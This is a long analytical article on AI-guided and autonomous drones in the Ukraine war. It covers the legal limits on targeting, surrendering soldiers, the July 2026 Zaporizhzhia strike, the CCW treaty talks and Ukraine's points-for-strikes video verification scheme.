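A pilot who marks a truck he can see switches on the function and decides to destroy that truck in one movement. The difference between those decisions matters when the target isn't yet in view. A pilot near Kharkiv with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and the software will refine the approach once its camera finds the target, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. He credited the guidance with a hit at about 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank.

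When drones select targets themselves, no pilot marks the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade, in which Lipa serves, have said the Bumblebee can also work without a pilot.

Ukrainian rules may already limit this. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of "interception". It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, and it doesn't quote the rule. If the rule applies to ground attacks and means what it appears to mean, locking on to a target from 2,000 metres and then losing the signal would hardly satisfy it. *How AI drones are influencing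 the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky expects the pressure to grow and has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Why experienced pilots still fly by hand

Andreasen reports in his Modern War Institute article that experienced Ukrainian pilots frequently fly the last stretch by hand instead of using the software, because they destroy more targets that way. They can choose the exact point of impact, follow a target that moves or is partly hidden, and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature.

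This seems to contradict CSIS, which found in 2025 that guidance raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, gave a similar figure in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, a rise from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade. Andreasen and CSIS may both be right. The CSIS figures come from Ukrainian military organisations and companies and seem to describe the average crew under jamming, whereas Andreasen describes experts, who probably have less to gain from guidance. He also counts destroyed targets, while the guided drones that CSIS studied usually hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour was thin.

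Experienced pilots keep watching the target until the end of the attack because it makes them more accurate, which also helps with the legal check. Guidance software helps novices most, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. Learning to tell an army truck from a farmer's in a poor picture probably takes much longer, and pilots used to get some of that practice while they learned to fly.

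If the lock slips from a truck to a shed or another vehicle, the pilot can easily correct it while the video link works. Without the link, the mistake may go unnoticed until the surveillance drone shows the explosion. Simple modules follow a patch of the image and can lose it in shadow or under trees. According to Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's newer software recognises the object and keeps following it. That should reduce lost targets, though software that looks for a truck after losing sight of it might find a different one.

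Recognising an object's type doesn't establish whether it is a lawful target. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told The Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "has not been solved". Andreasen points out that guidance also can't make up for an out-of-date position or a weak identification.

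### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The same division of labour causes less concern in air defence. Ukrainian operators who hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones pick a target and give the order, and the system does the rest, according to Hromadske. A Shahed has no crew and can't surrender, whereas a soldier can become unlawful to attack within a second, without changing his uniform or position.

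Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises that a soldier is in this position or should recognise it in the circumstances. Knowingly killing a protected soldier is a war crime. However, the law does not generally require an attacker to give an enemy soldier a chance to surrender first.

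The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, from May 2026, describes a case that tests this rule. In April an attack drone swooped on a Russian soldier in a field in eastern Ukraine. He saw it only when it was nearly on him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The video then cuts out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, shows his motionless body and zooms in on his face. The Spartan Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard had submitted both videos to the government scheme that awards points for strikes. The newspaper could not verify the videos and doesn't discuss whether the killing was lawful.

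If the videos are genuine, the man raised his hands and the drone's camera showed it, but what he meant is uncertain. Raised hands are the best-known sign of surrender, but people also throw up their arms in fright. He may have run to escape, in which case he would lose the protection, or he may have run only to get away from the explosion.

The videos also don't show whether the pilot could have reacted. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 to 60 metres. The delay must have been much shorter in Janusz's test, since he turned away just in front of a windshield. Even with no delay, a pilot needs perhaps a second to see the hands, understand the gesture and move the stick. From the description, this pilot had very little time, so it would be hard to prove that he knowingly killed a man who was surrendering. An investigator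 would need the complete recording, the drone's speed and the delay on its link, and would need to know whether guidance software was on, which the Post doesn't mention.

Article 41 makes protection depend on what a person does and requires forces that can't evacuate their prisoners to release them. It therefore doesn't support some soldiers' argument that nobody can surrender to an aircraft because it can't take prisoners. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a military lawyer gave this advice in 2007 to a helicopter crew in Iraq, who then killed two men who had tried to surrender. Surrender without infantry nearby may also be possible in practice. Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and drones and that its occupants had surrendered, though he gave no place or date and the Post could not verify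 it.

If the drone in the field had been flying on a target lock with no link to its pilot, nobody could have seen the raised hands through its camera, and the software would almost certainly have continued the attack. It compares the picture with stored examples and doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*. Better tracking doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because developers want a lock to hold when a soldier turns, crouches or runs behind a tree, and raising his hands is one more change of posture. A locked drone could also miss a dropped rifle, a white cloth or a medic kneeling beside the target.

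The pilot would probably not be guilty of a crime in that case, because he chose a lawful target and could not learn that its status had changed. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack once such a change becomes apparent, and the pilot could not see it without a picture. His commander would bear more responsibility if he had ordered locks on individual soldiers from two kilometres away when a pilot could have kept control.

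Crews deciding whether to strike a wounded soldier often have more time but less information. A surveillance drone can hover over a motionless man for minutes without showing whether he is dead, unconscious or pretending, or whether he has a weapon under him. A wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target, but the case is harder if he only crawls away from the crater, since he may be trying to escape or looking for help. Still, a crew deciding whether to send a second drone has much longer to think than the pilot in the field had, so it can't blame a mistake on haste.

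### What a pilot can refuse, and who would know

With a working link, the pilot sees more than anyone else in the chain at the moment of attack. He has live video and can often consult a navigator and the view from a second drone. If he locks onto a target and then loses the signal, he knows only what he saw up to the lock, when the target may have been a few pixels wide.

The pilot can take minutes to decide whether to hit a parked truck, within the limits of the battery. If he locks on at maximum range, he loses up to 100 seconds in which he could still learn something and act on it. He loses much less if he switches to guidance only when the link starts to fail, which is when Andreasen considers it most useful. With a man running in the open, he may have only a second or two to decide, with or without the software.

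The pilot can refuse to attack by steering away, which needs nobody's agreement. He may still lose the drone, because one with an armed warhead is often too dangerous to bring back, and he may have to explain the loss to whoever assigned the target. After the lock, his options depend on the product. Underdog lets him take back full control while the link holds. For VGI-9, another widely used system, CSIS describes only slight corrections to the drone's path after the lock, although its description of general Ukrainian practice says operators can override the software.

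FPV drones send video, so there could be records of pilots breaking off attacks, but neither the ministry nor the manufacturers publish how often this happens or why. If a pilot steers a drone into an empty field because he saw a child, the mission might be counted as one without a hit, just as it might if a jammer had brought the drone down. The recordings would show the difference if the unit kept them and somebody reviewed the failed attacks.

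## Attacks in which software picks the target

In autonomous targeting, people choose where to send the drone and what kind of object it should attack, and the software selects the particular object once the drone arrives. By contrast, a pilot who locks onto a truck and then loses the signal has already chosen the truck. With autonomous targeting, a person can reject a wrong target only before launch, without having seen it.

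### What people still decide

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Their users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The weapon compares features its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or movement, with a stored target profile (Outlook India, 2026). The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition excludes terminal guidance to a target that a person has marked.

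People can still limit such a weapon. The ICRC wants states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use. These limits depend on one another. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes, so a commander who lets it search for ten minutes without setting a boundary has authorised an attack anywhere within that distance.

The type of target matters most. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military by nature. Others become lawful targets only through their use, and lose that status when the use ends. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. Software that recognises buses can't distinguish between these uses, because the bus looks the same in both.

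A commander can therefore make a real check before an autonomous attack, but only of the place and the category of target. Suppose he wants to send a drone to look for howitzers along a forest track. He can watch the track on video beforehand, ask patrols whether anyone still lives nearby, and cancel the mission if he has doubts. This might be a better review than nine seconds spent on a cropped still image. But it becomes less reliable with every minute between his last look and the attack, and it would not cover a forester who drives up the track after the launch.

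### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The station was 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones transmitted no radio signals and had no link through which an operator could watch or recall them. As one of them approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

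The New York Times published this account on 24 August. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relay it. Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that no person picked the target. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. The Ukrainians have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but they also let the reporters see hardware.

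Drones recovered in the region carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision, and Nvidia confirmed to the Times that the device in the newspaper's photographs was genuine. The device's data was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code that specified what the drone should attack.

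Only the code with the target categories supports the claim that the software selects objects. According to the experts, it showed that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain things, including propane tanks. The missing antennas don't prove autonomous targeting because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without them could be flying a pre-programmed route, which the terrain images would also help it follow.

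Rzeczpospolita also reports that the two drones the journalists saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The Insider describes the computers as coming from other Russian drones, whereas International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* includes debris from the 6 July strike among the sources. If the readable module came from another drone, investigators had to infer that the one that killed three people carried the same software and was running it. That is a reasonable inference about drones that flew in the same area without radio links, but it is harder to test because the drone missed. If it had hit a propane tank, the point of impact would have been evidence of what it was aiming at. The published accounts mention no log of what its software detected in the last seconds.

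Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports her view as conditional on the findings holding up.

People may have made more of the decisions in this strike than the headlines suggest. The Insider and Rzeczpospolita write that the operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, while Hindustan Times writes that they sent it to an area without designating a target. If the operators picked the station, the software chose only which part of it to hit. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." That describes at most the last few seconds, after Russian personnel had decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city and to use software trained on propane tanks.

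That earlier decision needed a legal check that better software could not have provided. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military one, for example because it regularly fuels army vehicles. A category such as "propane tank" doesn't show how a site is used. Local services told the newspaper that drones of this kind had attacked petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. If the drone had flown perfectly on 6 July, it would probably have hit a tank of flammable gas close to an apartment building, and the explosion might have killed more people.

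### V2U and a computer anyone can buy

Ukraine's military intelligence had already described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it says can select its own targets. The V2U also uses a Jetson Orin and navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, International Business Times reports, citing Cybernews. Ukrainian analysts think the Russians chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. Much of the drone consists of commercial parts, including an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony sensor and many Chinese components. According to Rzeczpospolita, the Russians are now testing autonomous systems near Zaporizhzhia on the V2U and the Molniya, a mass-produced attack drone.

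Ukrainian intelligence has also found Jetson modules in a variant of the Shahed attack drone and in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. The presence of a module doesn't establish that a weapon picks its own targets, because the same computer can match terrain images for navigation or hold a lock on a target that a person marked. Telling these uses apart requires examining the software. The module in the S-71M dated from March 2025, after Western governments had restricted exports to Russia. Nvidia says that it does not sell Jetson modules in Russia and can't trace what resellers do with them. Prices start at 249 dollars, so a tighter embargo would probably raise Russia's costs without stopping development of these weapons.

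### One account of a Ukrainian test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says Ukrainian forces have used fully autonomous drones to kill. He told New Scientist this at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). By his account, ten quadcopters took part in a single test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that once in "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. No video of the attack exists, but later flights over the area found dead Russian soldiers.

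The account depends entirely on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and gains from a reputation for advanced technology. Kyiv has not confirmed it. The bodies are weak evidence, because artillery and ordinary drones were killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar throughout that summer. They also can't show whether a man was already wounded or had raised his hands when a drone targeted him.

Even if the account is accurate, a test like this could hardly show that the software was safe to use. Without video, the developers could count bodies afterwards, but they could not learn what else the software had evaluated as targets or how close the drones had come to attacking them. The published accounts don't explain why there was only one test. The results may have been poor, commanders may have objected, or pilots with terminal guidance may have done the job well enough.

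Small Wars Journal writes that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. But in 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya had already described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that their users had programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

### Ukraine's ban and its missing text

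Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but published descriptions of its rule differ. Small Wars Journal states that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of intercepting a target, while UNITED24 Media describes a ban on fully autonomous operation. The second account is more plausible, because a ban on all AI in the final stage would outlaw the terminal guidance that the ministry tested in September.

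Neither outlet quotes the rule, so its legal status is unclear. It may be an order, which soldiers must obey and superiors can punish them for breaking, or only a policy, which a minister can change without telling anyone. The 2024 test, if it happened, may have broken the rule, been exempt from it or taken place before it existed.

Ukraine's statements about its practice are more consistent. The ministry says that a person makes the decision with both Shahed interceptors and guided attack drones. In its 2025 study, CSIS treated full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical to the decision to attack.

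Sometimes only a setting prevents a weapon from firing automatically. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The company has not enabled automatic firing because it worries about friendly fire. "We can enable it", its head said, once soldiers have given enough feedback to show when it would be safe. The risk to Ukraine's own troops will shrink as the software gets better at telling friend from foe, but better recognition of uniforms would do much less to protect a Russian soldier who wants to surrender.

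Večernji list's *'Ministar dronova' mijenja pravila ratovanja* reports that Fedorov, as defence minister, called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and said that countries which have them will be protected. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, relays a report in The Atlantic about a plan to ground flights around Moscow. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming, and that preparations stopped in July 2026. An official in the president's office denied that the project had existed. Identifying a target despite jamming could mean only recognising an airport that a planner had already chosen, so the report is not good evidence that Ukraine was about to abandon its rule.

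### The case for letting software choose

Jamming is the most practical argument for loosening the rule. A drone that picks its own target needs no control link that can be jammed, and if it transmits nothing, it doesn't reveal where its operator is. But terminal guidance already solves part of this problem, and The Fourth Law says its module costs from 150 dollars. Autonomous targeting adds most when the signal fails before the pilot can see a target to mark, for instance far behind the front or in a valley. Fibre-optic cables and mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, also help against jamming. Russia relied more on mesh networks after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. However, cables limit a drone's range and relays can be shot down, so these remedies only partly answer the argument.

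The manpower argument for letting software pick the target is harder to dispute, since Ukraine is short of soldiers and an FPV pilot can fly only one drone at a time. If a flight takes 20 minutes, a pilot makes three attacks an hour. A crew that only had to launch drones could send out several times as many, and could leave before the Russians found its position. But somebody would have spent most of the time saved looking through the drone's camera, so an army can't save all of that time and still have a person check the target.

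Small Wars Journal sets out the argument that once one side uses swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences. This is persuasive for defence against drones and missiles, because an operator may have only seconds to respond and the target has no crew. It is much less persuasive for attacks on a parked truck or an infantry position, where the attacker usually isn't short of time. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, any Russian violations would not release Ukraine from its obligations towards civilians.

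Developers also argue that their software can recognise objects more precisely than a human pilot under battlefield conditions, which may well be true of a tank in a blurry picture. The ICRC responds that it has seen widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced conflicts, not better outcomes for civilians. Neither claim is enough to judge how a particular drone would perform. That would require testing it over ground with civilian traffic and reporting what it wrongly selected.

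### The case against

When software picks the target, the first problem is distinction, the duty to separate military targets from civilians. In the earlier example of a quiet sector, only about one software alert in eight was correct, and an operator could discard the other seven. A drone that attacked on its first alert would go for the wrong thing about seven times in eight. Some of those false targets would be shadows or empty ground. Developers could make the software require stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real targets, and the safety of civilians on that road would depend on where someone had set the threshold.

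The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. Its concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also mentions the prohibition of "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Drones that recognise soldiers but not surrender may have much the same result for people in the search area as an order to take no prisoners, even if the commander gave no such order.

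Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Someone who knows the target can estimate both. A commander who knows only the area and the category of target has to judge every attack the drone might make there, and so should assume the worst plausible case, such as a truck beside a bus stop. Commanders can make this judgement for a stretch of empty steppe. In a city, assuming the worst plausible case should rule out most such missions. Operators can't leave the weighing to software that recognises a propane tank but was never trained to count the people around it.

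Commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, according to a Small Wars Journal article that also asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would answer for an unlawful strike. The argument from accountability is sometimes overstated, because somebody always launched the drone, set the area and loaded the target profile. The main difficulty is proving who was at fault. A pilot's video usually also appears on a screen in the command post, but a drone without a link destroys its recording when it explodes. An investigator may also be unable to show that the commander knew the software made a certain kind of mistake, and the commander can truthfully say that he never saw the victim. Armies could reduce this problem by keeping the launch order, the boundaries and a copy of the software for every autonomous mission.

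### The text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of experts adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, outlined the report to the preparatory committee the following week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, requires human judgement and control, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. It leaves open whether any of this will become binding.

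Shortly before the final session, the ICRC analysed the draft. It welcomed a ban on using autonomous weapons where the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable and traceable. But the draft lacked two limits that the ICRC considers essential. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the drafters had removed an earlier provision that limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

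If those limits had been binding law, the first would have prohibited the attack that Kokhanovskyy describes. The second would have prohibited software that searches for propane tanks at petrol stations, regardless of who buys fuel there.

The final text probably did not restore them. Austria told the committee that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human rights groups complained that the document weakened civilian protection, according to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a machine-written summary. Hindustan Times reported in October that the text was still unpublished.

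### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

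At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that the existing law of war fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide on its form. In 2023 a Russian diplomat had acknowledged that many delegations put human control first and said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

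The overnight talks ended shortly before five on Saturday morning. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian, describes the result as a much weaker mandate, under which states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), which gives the organisers' side, reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and can recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

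Those 163 states could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, but a treaty that Russia didn't join would not bind it in Ukraine. Any treaty that allowed terminal guidance and banned autonomous targeting would also be hard to enforce, because the two kinds of drone can share an airframe, camera and computer. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia software only because its makers had left it unencrypted. If the makers encrypt the next module, the wreckage will contain a camera and a common computer but no antenna, which would fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates just as well.

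## Video evidence and points after the strike

An FPV drone destroys itself when it hits, but the video it sent back survives. Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, better known as ePoints, began as a trial in 2024. Units submit their videos to earn points for proven hits, then exchange the points for drones and other equipment. For many strikes at the front, the checking of these videos is probably the only time anyone outside the chain of command looks at what happened.

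### From the explosion to the next order

To earn points for a hit, a crew needs two recordings of it. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, that one comes from the attack drone as it approaches and the other from a second drone that zooms in on the result. The Washington Post also reports a minimum of two videos. Crews often lack one of them because the attack drone's picture fails just before impact or the second drone is busy correcting artillery fire. The unit then earns nothing, even if it destroyed the target. A pilot from another regiment said his flights 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines didn't count for this reason.

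The unit uploads its videos to Delta. Analysts in Kyiv watch them, decide whether the drone hit the target or destroyed it, and award the points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Staff from the digital ministry and the state communications service used to do this work. Brave1 took it over in August 2025, UNITED24 Media reported.

Brave1 also runs the online market where units spend their points. In 2025 it offered more than 1,600 products, from drones to jammers and ground robots. Units order directly from the manufacturer and the defence ministry pays. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency, in *UAH 266 Million Worth of Equipment Delivered Through the Army of Drones* (2025), put delivery at ten days. If that held, it was a big improvement, because two months earlier a company commander had told Shevko that she had been waiting for her drones since January. Laichter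 (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that units ordered equipment worth $1 billion in the market's first year.

### What a target is worth

Officials often change the point values. *Points for kills*, a Politico report from Kyiv (Melkozerova, 2025), gives the values for April 2025. The reward for infantry targets doubled in September 2025, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. The Post reported that the full list was classified by May 2026, but The Times printed two of the values that month. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* repeats them.

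| Target | Points | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 | Before April 2025 | Melkozerova |
| Soldier killed | 6 | April 2025 | Melkozerova |
| Soldier killed | 12 | May 2026 | NDTV |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | May 2026 | NDTV |
| Soldier captured | Ten times a kill | 2025 | BBC |
| Drone operator killed | Twice an infantryman | April 2026 | Laichter |
| Tank damaged | 20 | April 2025 | Melkozerova |
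| Tank destroyed | 40 | April 2025 | Melkozerova |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | April 2025 | Melkozerova |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times a piston-engined one | December 2026 | Laichter |

The dates don't fit together perfectly. Shevko already gave 12 points for an infantryman in June 2025, three months before the official doubling.

A Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43 points in April 2025. If the price has stayed the same, a unit needed to kill 22 soldiers to earn one at the original rate, eight at the second rate and four at the third. Capturing one prisoner, worth 120 points, would earn nearly enough for three.

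Outsiders can still follow the direction of the changes, because the ministry announces new multipliers, such as the one for jet drones. But none of these accounts gives a point value for a car, a house or a dugout, and a mistaken strike on one of those is more likely to kill civilians than a mistaken strike on a tank.

### What the totals count

Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The monthly total rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that it reached 257,264 in October.

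Besides strikes on soldiers and vehicles, these totals include shelters, weapons and enemy drones shot down, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. For 2025, Military Times lists almost 240,000 hits on personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on drones. That leaves about 457,000 hits, or 56 percent, outside the published breakdown. Many of them may be hits on shelters, which are often buildings or holes in the ground where a camera cannot see who is inside.

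The monthly figures also keep changing after officials announce them. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, gave a March total of just over 151,200, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). In November the ministry's series, published in UA.News' *The defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets* (2026), listed about 157,200 for March. Reviewers had probably finished checking late claims by then. The same delay may also explain part of the apparent drop in early November, from about 8,300 hits a day to 5,700.

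Fedorov called the March targets "destroyed". Averre points out that a confirmed hit, officially a "verified" one, means only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived.

President Zelensky said in January 2026, "We clearly record every single hit." That may well be accurate, but the total leaves out every attack that missed. The first drone that the assault regiment sent after the running soldier missed him. If a later one hit him, the month's total went up by one and the miss was not counted. If half of all attacks fail, October's total leaves out another 257,000 attacks, some of which will have hit something else. The total also doesn't include refused targets or measure how carefully crews chose the ones they hit.

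### False claims and double counting

Reviewers can catch a claim that the video contradicts, but in one documented case they at first failed to. *Destruction rating*, written around January 2025 by the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov, describes a brigade that reported more destroyed targets in December 2024 than Ukraine's best-known drone units. Butusov had himself proposed ranking units by destroyed targets. Other units fighting in the same area knew roughly what had happened there and did not believe the brigade's figures.

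Butusov found that the brigade had hit many real targets but that the database also contained errors. It listed one soldier's death several times, recorded two assault groups of four men as killed although the video showed otherwise, and recorded an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. He blames looser checking inside the brigade and confusion in Kyiv, where the president's office had taken over the distribution of drones and nobody was sure whom the reviewers answered to.

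After a second review, the brigade lost 300 points. At the early rate of two or three points a soldier, that equals the points for 100 to 150 dead infantrymen. Neighbouring units had raised the alarm, so the reviewers opened strike reports to them for cross-checking. This is a sensible reform because the neighbours know the ground and have a reason to look. Its drawback, which Butusov himself mentions, is that units compete for targets when they can see each other's results.

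Duplicate claims can be honest. Artillery, mortars and several drones may all attack the same group of soldiers, and each crew may believe that it made the kill. A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits.

Fabricated video is a newer risk, though the best-known accusation against Ukrainian units comes from a fabricated journalistic investigation. Russian channels spread it in May 2026, claiming that Ukrainian soldiers uploaded old or AI-generated clips to Delta. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found that it named no authors, offered no evidence and probably used a synthetic narrator. Ukrinform is a state agency, and it says Delta has ways of verifying footage but does not describe them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare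 Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that some Russian units may use altered footage to deceive their own commanders about captured ground. Two videos from different drones are harder to fake consistently than one, which is a good reason to keep the rule.

### Could the footage expose an unlawful strike?

In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), US Army lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski argue that the demand for visual proof supports the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The recordings give investigators something to examine, and crews who know this should be less likely to break the law.

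They acknowledge a gap in their argument, since they couldn't establish whether units must submit all their footage. If units don't have to, they could withhold footage of a questionable attack. The argument also assumes, without citing a rule, that Ukraine awards points only for lawful strikes. They write that the system doesn't appear designed to let leaders question operational decisions. If that is right, a crew has little reason to expect an analyst to ask why it attacked, and the deterrent is weak.

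The videos show the approach and the result, so they can help establish that a soldier had dropped his weapon or that a child was standing beside the targeted truck. They are poor evidence of whether attacking a house was a violation, because that depends on what observers saw or heard beforehand.

The Spartan Brigade submitted its own videos of the Russian soldier who raised his hands. The Post doesn't report whether the brigade received its points or whether any reviewer questioned the killing. The brigade evidently didn't expect the videos to cause it trouble. The BBC's description of the analysts' work covers hits, damage and points but doesn't mention a lawyer.

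The scheme could still create legal duties for people further up the chain of command. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders who learn that their subordinates have violated the law to act, if necessary with disciplinary or criminal proceedings. A commander whose unit uploads a recording of a possible war crime would find it hard to claim later that he could not have known. The December 2024 deduction was a penalty for bad counting. Using footage to investigate how a unit chose its targets would require a reviewer with a different task and a way for that reviewer to refer cases to a prosecutor.

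### Whether points change what crews attack

Critics and officials agree that points influence crews. Fedorov told a conference in April 2025 that raising the reward for a soldier from two points to six had doubled the number of Russians killed within a month. Critics cite the period before that increase. Shevko reports that drone teams chased armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close. According to an undated Kyiv Independent article on the unit rankings, some operators also hesitated to strike infantry and waited for heavier equipment.

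Fedorov's claim about a single month is hard to check, but the later doubling is easier to check. In the two months to early October 2025, Ukraine confirmed 130,000 hits, according to Euromaidan Press. A quarter of them were on personnel, or about 16,000 a month. In March 2026 the figure was more than double that, at 35,300 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. Fedorov said the increase had "paid off".

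But all confirmed hits rose faster over the same period, from about 65,000 a month to 157,200, and the share of soldiers among them fell from 25 to about 22 percent. Hits on soldiers then stopped growing, averaging around 30,000 a month from January to mid-November 2026, while the overall total kept climbing. The comparison is rough, since one hit can wound several men and new categories such as air defence have added to the total. Still, if the higher reward had shifted crews from other targets to infantry, soldiers' share of hits should have gone up.

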